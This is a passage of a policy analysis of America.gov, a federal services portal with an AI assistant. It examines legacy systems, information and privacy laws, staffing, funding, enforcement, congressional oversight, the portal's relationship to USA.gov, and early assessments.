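America.gov can take an application only if the agency's own system can receive it. In his 2025 design order, *Improving Our Nation Through Better Design* (Federal Register), Trump complained of "a high financial cost to maintaining legacy systems". Many of these systems process records in overnight batches or need a trained employee to operate them. They were not designed to respond to another website within a second or two.

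Until 2025, scheduled downtime made Social Security's online accounts unavailable for about 29 hours a week. The agency has since ended that downtime, so old systems do not make integration impossible. But each agency has to solve such problems in its own software.

Contracts can hinder integration as much as software does. Government Executive reported that the September order on veterans' records requires a broad review of technology contracts at Veterans Affairs and Defense. If a contractor maintains the only software that can export a record, the department may have to negotiate and pay for a change before it can share that record.

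### Laws that take time to satisfy

An executive order cannot waive the statutes that govern how agencies collect and share information. Several of them require work before a new service opens:

| Law | When it applies | What the agency must do first |
|---|---|---|
| Paperwork Reduction Act | It asks the public new or substantially different questions | Take public comments for 60 days, then for another 30, and get OMB's approval |
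| Privacy Act: notices | It creates a system of records or a new routine use | Report to OMB and Congress, publish a notice and allow 30 days for comments |
| Privacy Act: computer matching | It compares files with another agency to check eligibility for benefits | Sign an agreement, which lasts at most 18 months before renewal, and have a review board approve it |
| E-Government Act, section 208 | It develops or buys technology that collects identifiable information | Assess the effects on privacy |
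| Internal Revenue Code, section 6103 | It wants to share tax information | Find an exception in the statute or get the taxpayer's consent |

Approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act often takes six months or more. If an agency waits for OMB's memo and then redesigns a form, the public probably won't see the new version before the second half of 2027. OMB could shorten its own review but not the comment periods.

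Agencies can avoid most of this delay by putting their existing questions on America.gov unchanged, because OMB can approve minor changes without new rounds of comment. The fastest way to comply may therefore leave confusing questions in place. Someone who struggled with a question about income on the old site would find the same question on the new one, though the assistant might help explain it.

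### Staff

In late October, Government Executive linked cuts in the federal workforce to lower satisfaction scores across government services. Only the State Department and GSA, which the first stage of the project depends on heavily, scored higher than a year earlier. The other agencies will have to connect their services to America.gov while the public is less satisfied with those services.

GSA also has staffing problems. On the day of the launch, FedScoop's *Websites ‘in jeopardy’ amid U.S. Web Design System takeover, coalition tells GSA* (2026) covered a letter from a coalition of dozens of software developers. Administration officials had changed the leadership of the U.S. Web Design System, introduced new AI tools and shut out members of its open-source community. The dispute matters indirectly to America.gov because agencies use the design system to build the pages that the site sends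 people to.

With fewer staff, agencies also have fewer people to check what AI produces. An information technology official at the Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts, according to a FedScoop headline listed alongside *Google launches Gemini for government services as new ‘agentic solution’* (Will, 2026). If other departments are in the same position, they will struggle to provide the human review that OMB requires when AI contributes to a decision against someone.

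### Money

Trump signed the order two days before fiscal year 2027 began, long after agencies had prepared their budget requests for that year. The first regular request that can include the work is the one for fiscal 2028, due in February 2027, and funding from it would not be available before October 2027.

Until then, agencies will mostly have to pay for the work from their existing technology budgets. They may spend money only on purposes Congress has approved, and the Antideficiency Act forbids them to spend more than they have. An agency can move some programmers from other projects to America.gov, but those projects will take longer.

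GSA pays for USAGov and other shared public services from the Federal Citizen Services Fund. Congress gave the fund $90 million for 2023 and $75 million for 2024. It is unclear how much of America.gov's cost this fund covers and how much the White House or other accounts cover. For comparison, GSA wanted $15 million in 2022 just to start turning USA.gov into a site where people could complete transactions.

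The price of AI is also uncertain. Will reported on 20 October that Google's deal to supply Gemini for 47 cents per agency was set to expire on 15 November, not at the end of 2026 as GSA had first announced. America.gov may have separate terms. A chatbot costs more to run as more people use it because the model has to write new answers, while showing an ordinary web page again costs almost nothing.

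Agencies could save some money on identity checks. Vought noted that they often pay companies to verify personal details for which the government may already hold the official record. Savings will vary, and an agency that has never needed to verify identities will save nothing.

### What happens if an agency is late

Executive orders seldom set penalties for missing a deadline, and no account of this one mentions any. The president can press an agency head to act or, in most departments, dismiss them. OMB can raise a missed deadline when it reviews the agency's budget. A White House is unlikely to use such strong powers over one website when it needs the same official's help with many other things.

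Publicity may work better. The Login.gov memorandum requires agency heads who cannot offer the sign-in on time to certify this personally and share the notice with Congress. OMB could apply the same rule to services that miss their date for joining America.gov. The House oversight committee has publicly graded agencies on how well they manage information technology since 2015. A public list of covered services, with the date each is due to connect, would let anyone see which agencies were behind.

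#### Why the public cannot sue to enforce the order

If people still have to fill in a paper form in 2029 for a service that should be on America.gov, a court would almost certainly not order the agency to connect it. Courts generally do not let private citizens enforce an executive order unless Congress has given it the force of law. Modern orders, including Biden's 2021 order, also nearly always contain a clause saying that they create no enforceable rights. Trump's orders routinely include this clause, so this one very probably does.

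The Administrative Procedure Act lets people sue when an agency unlawfully withholds an action. But in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court limited such claims to specific actions that the law requires an agency to take. Missing a deadline set only by an executive order or an OMB memo is unlikely to support such a claim.

People can sue if an agency breaks a statute while carrying out the order. They could sue GSA under the Privacy Act, for instance, if it kept searchable profiles of America.gov users without publishing a notice. Unions and a retirees' group made a similar claim in 2025 about DOGE's access to Social Security records. A federal judge restricted the access, but in June the Supreme Court allowed it while the case continued. Agencies may therefore be able to keep sharing data for months or years while a court considers even a plausible privacy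 claim.

### Oversight by Congress and auditors

Democrats are about to take control of Congress and its committees, which can demand documents and question officials about America.gov. Congress could also fund the project, which the order cannot do, or forbid agencies to spend money on part of it. Either would need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

Congress may find it harder to get information from the site's suppliers. *Trump exec order pushes White House as gatekeeper between contractors and Congress* (Wakeman, 2026) describes a November directive that lets agencies suspend or bar companies that fail to comply. If the directive covers Google's and xAI's work on America.gov, a congressional committee may have to go through the White House before asking either company how the assistant handles political questions.

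GSA is easier to audit than the National Design Studio. GSA's inspector general uncovered the false claims about Login.gov in 2023 and can examine the website that GSA hosts. The studio belongs to the White House, which has no inspector general. If the studio writes the assistant's instructions and GSA only runs the servers, the most important decisions could be harder to audit than the hosting.

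### The future of USA.gov

GSA does not appear to have announced what will happen to USA.gov. The E-Government Act requires the government to maintain a portal but does not specify its web address. GSA changed the site's name from FirstGov to USA.gov in 2007 under the same law, so it could probably make America.gov the official portal without asking Congress. The new site would then have to meet the statute's requirements for the portal, such as arranging information by topic instead of by agency where practicable.

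America.gov and USA.gov have nearly the same purpose. In an earlier pledge to the Open Government Partnership, an international body through which governments commit to reforms, the United States promised to "Reconstitute USA.gov as the Front Door to the U.S. Government". It described USA.gov as a publishing platform for federal, state and local governments, and promised to help people find services according to their own goals.

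Running both USA.gov and America.gov indefinitely would confuse people and cost more. But America.gov needs USA.gov's large set of pages that people have written and checked in plain English and Spanish. These pages are a natural source for the assistant's answers, and everyone who opens one sees the same text. They would also remain useful if the assistant broke down or refused to answer a question. GSA could reasonably send visitors to America.gov by default while keeping these pages and the staff who maintain them.

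### Assessments since the launch

Ed Forst, who leads GSA, called America.gov a "moonshot" at a Google conference in October. Will quotes him as saying he supports it because "if we get it right, more people will do more with the government". At the same event, Karen Dahut, who runs Google's public-sector business, said Gemini would help more than 100 million people get access to public resources. Google supplies the model, and the 100 million figure is a goal, not a count of users.

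Forst's argument implies that agencies should prepare for more applications. Many people who qualify for benefits never apply, often because the process puts them off. If America.gov makes applying easier, more of them will apply, and some agencies will have fewer employees to decide their applications. People could then wait longer for an answer, even though the form takes less time.

*Ex-government tech leaders pitch new vision for America.gov* (Robles, 2026) reports on a proposal by former government technologists to change the systems that determine eligibility and enrol people in federal and state benefit programmes. This is a much bigger job than building a portal, especially for programmes like Medicaid, where each state has its own system. But whether a family gets help, and how soon, depends on those systems.

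Other technologists told FedScoop that the site should be judged by whether it can securely make services easier to get, and that the chatbot did not yet do this. Conservatives have also asked for more, for example in *America.gov Built a Front Door. Show Us the House* (Rogers, 2026), a column published on 16 October by the conservative site Townhall.

These criticisms are fair, but they can understate the value of a good guide. In work that predates America.gov, the public-policy scholars Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan distinguish the burden of learning about a programme from the burden of complying with its rules and the stress of the experience. America.gov already reduces the first burden when its answers are right. A widow who finds out she qualifies for survivor benefits has gained something valuable, even if she still has to apply elsewhere. The site has so far done little to make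 compliance easier or the experience less stressful.

Bati proposed judging the project by "the hours that we're saving Americans at home". The government has a baseline because the Paperwork Reduction Act requires agencies to estimate how long each form takes. Those estimates are rough and often leave out the time people spend working out what to do or waiting on the phone. A fair comparison would time real applicants on both America.gov and the older route, from their first question to the agency's decision, and include those who gave up.
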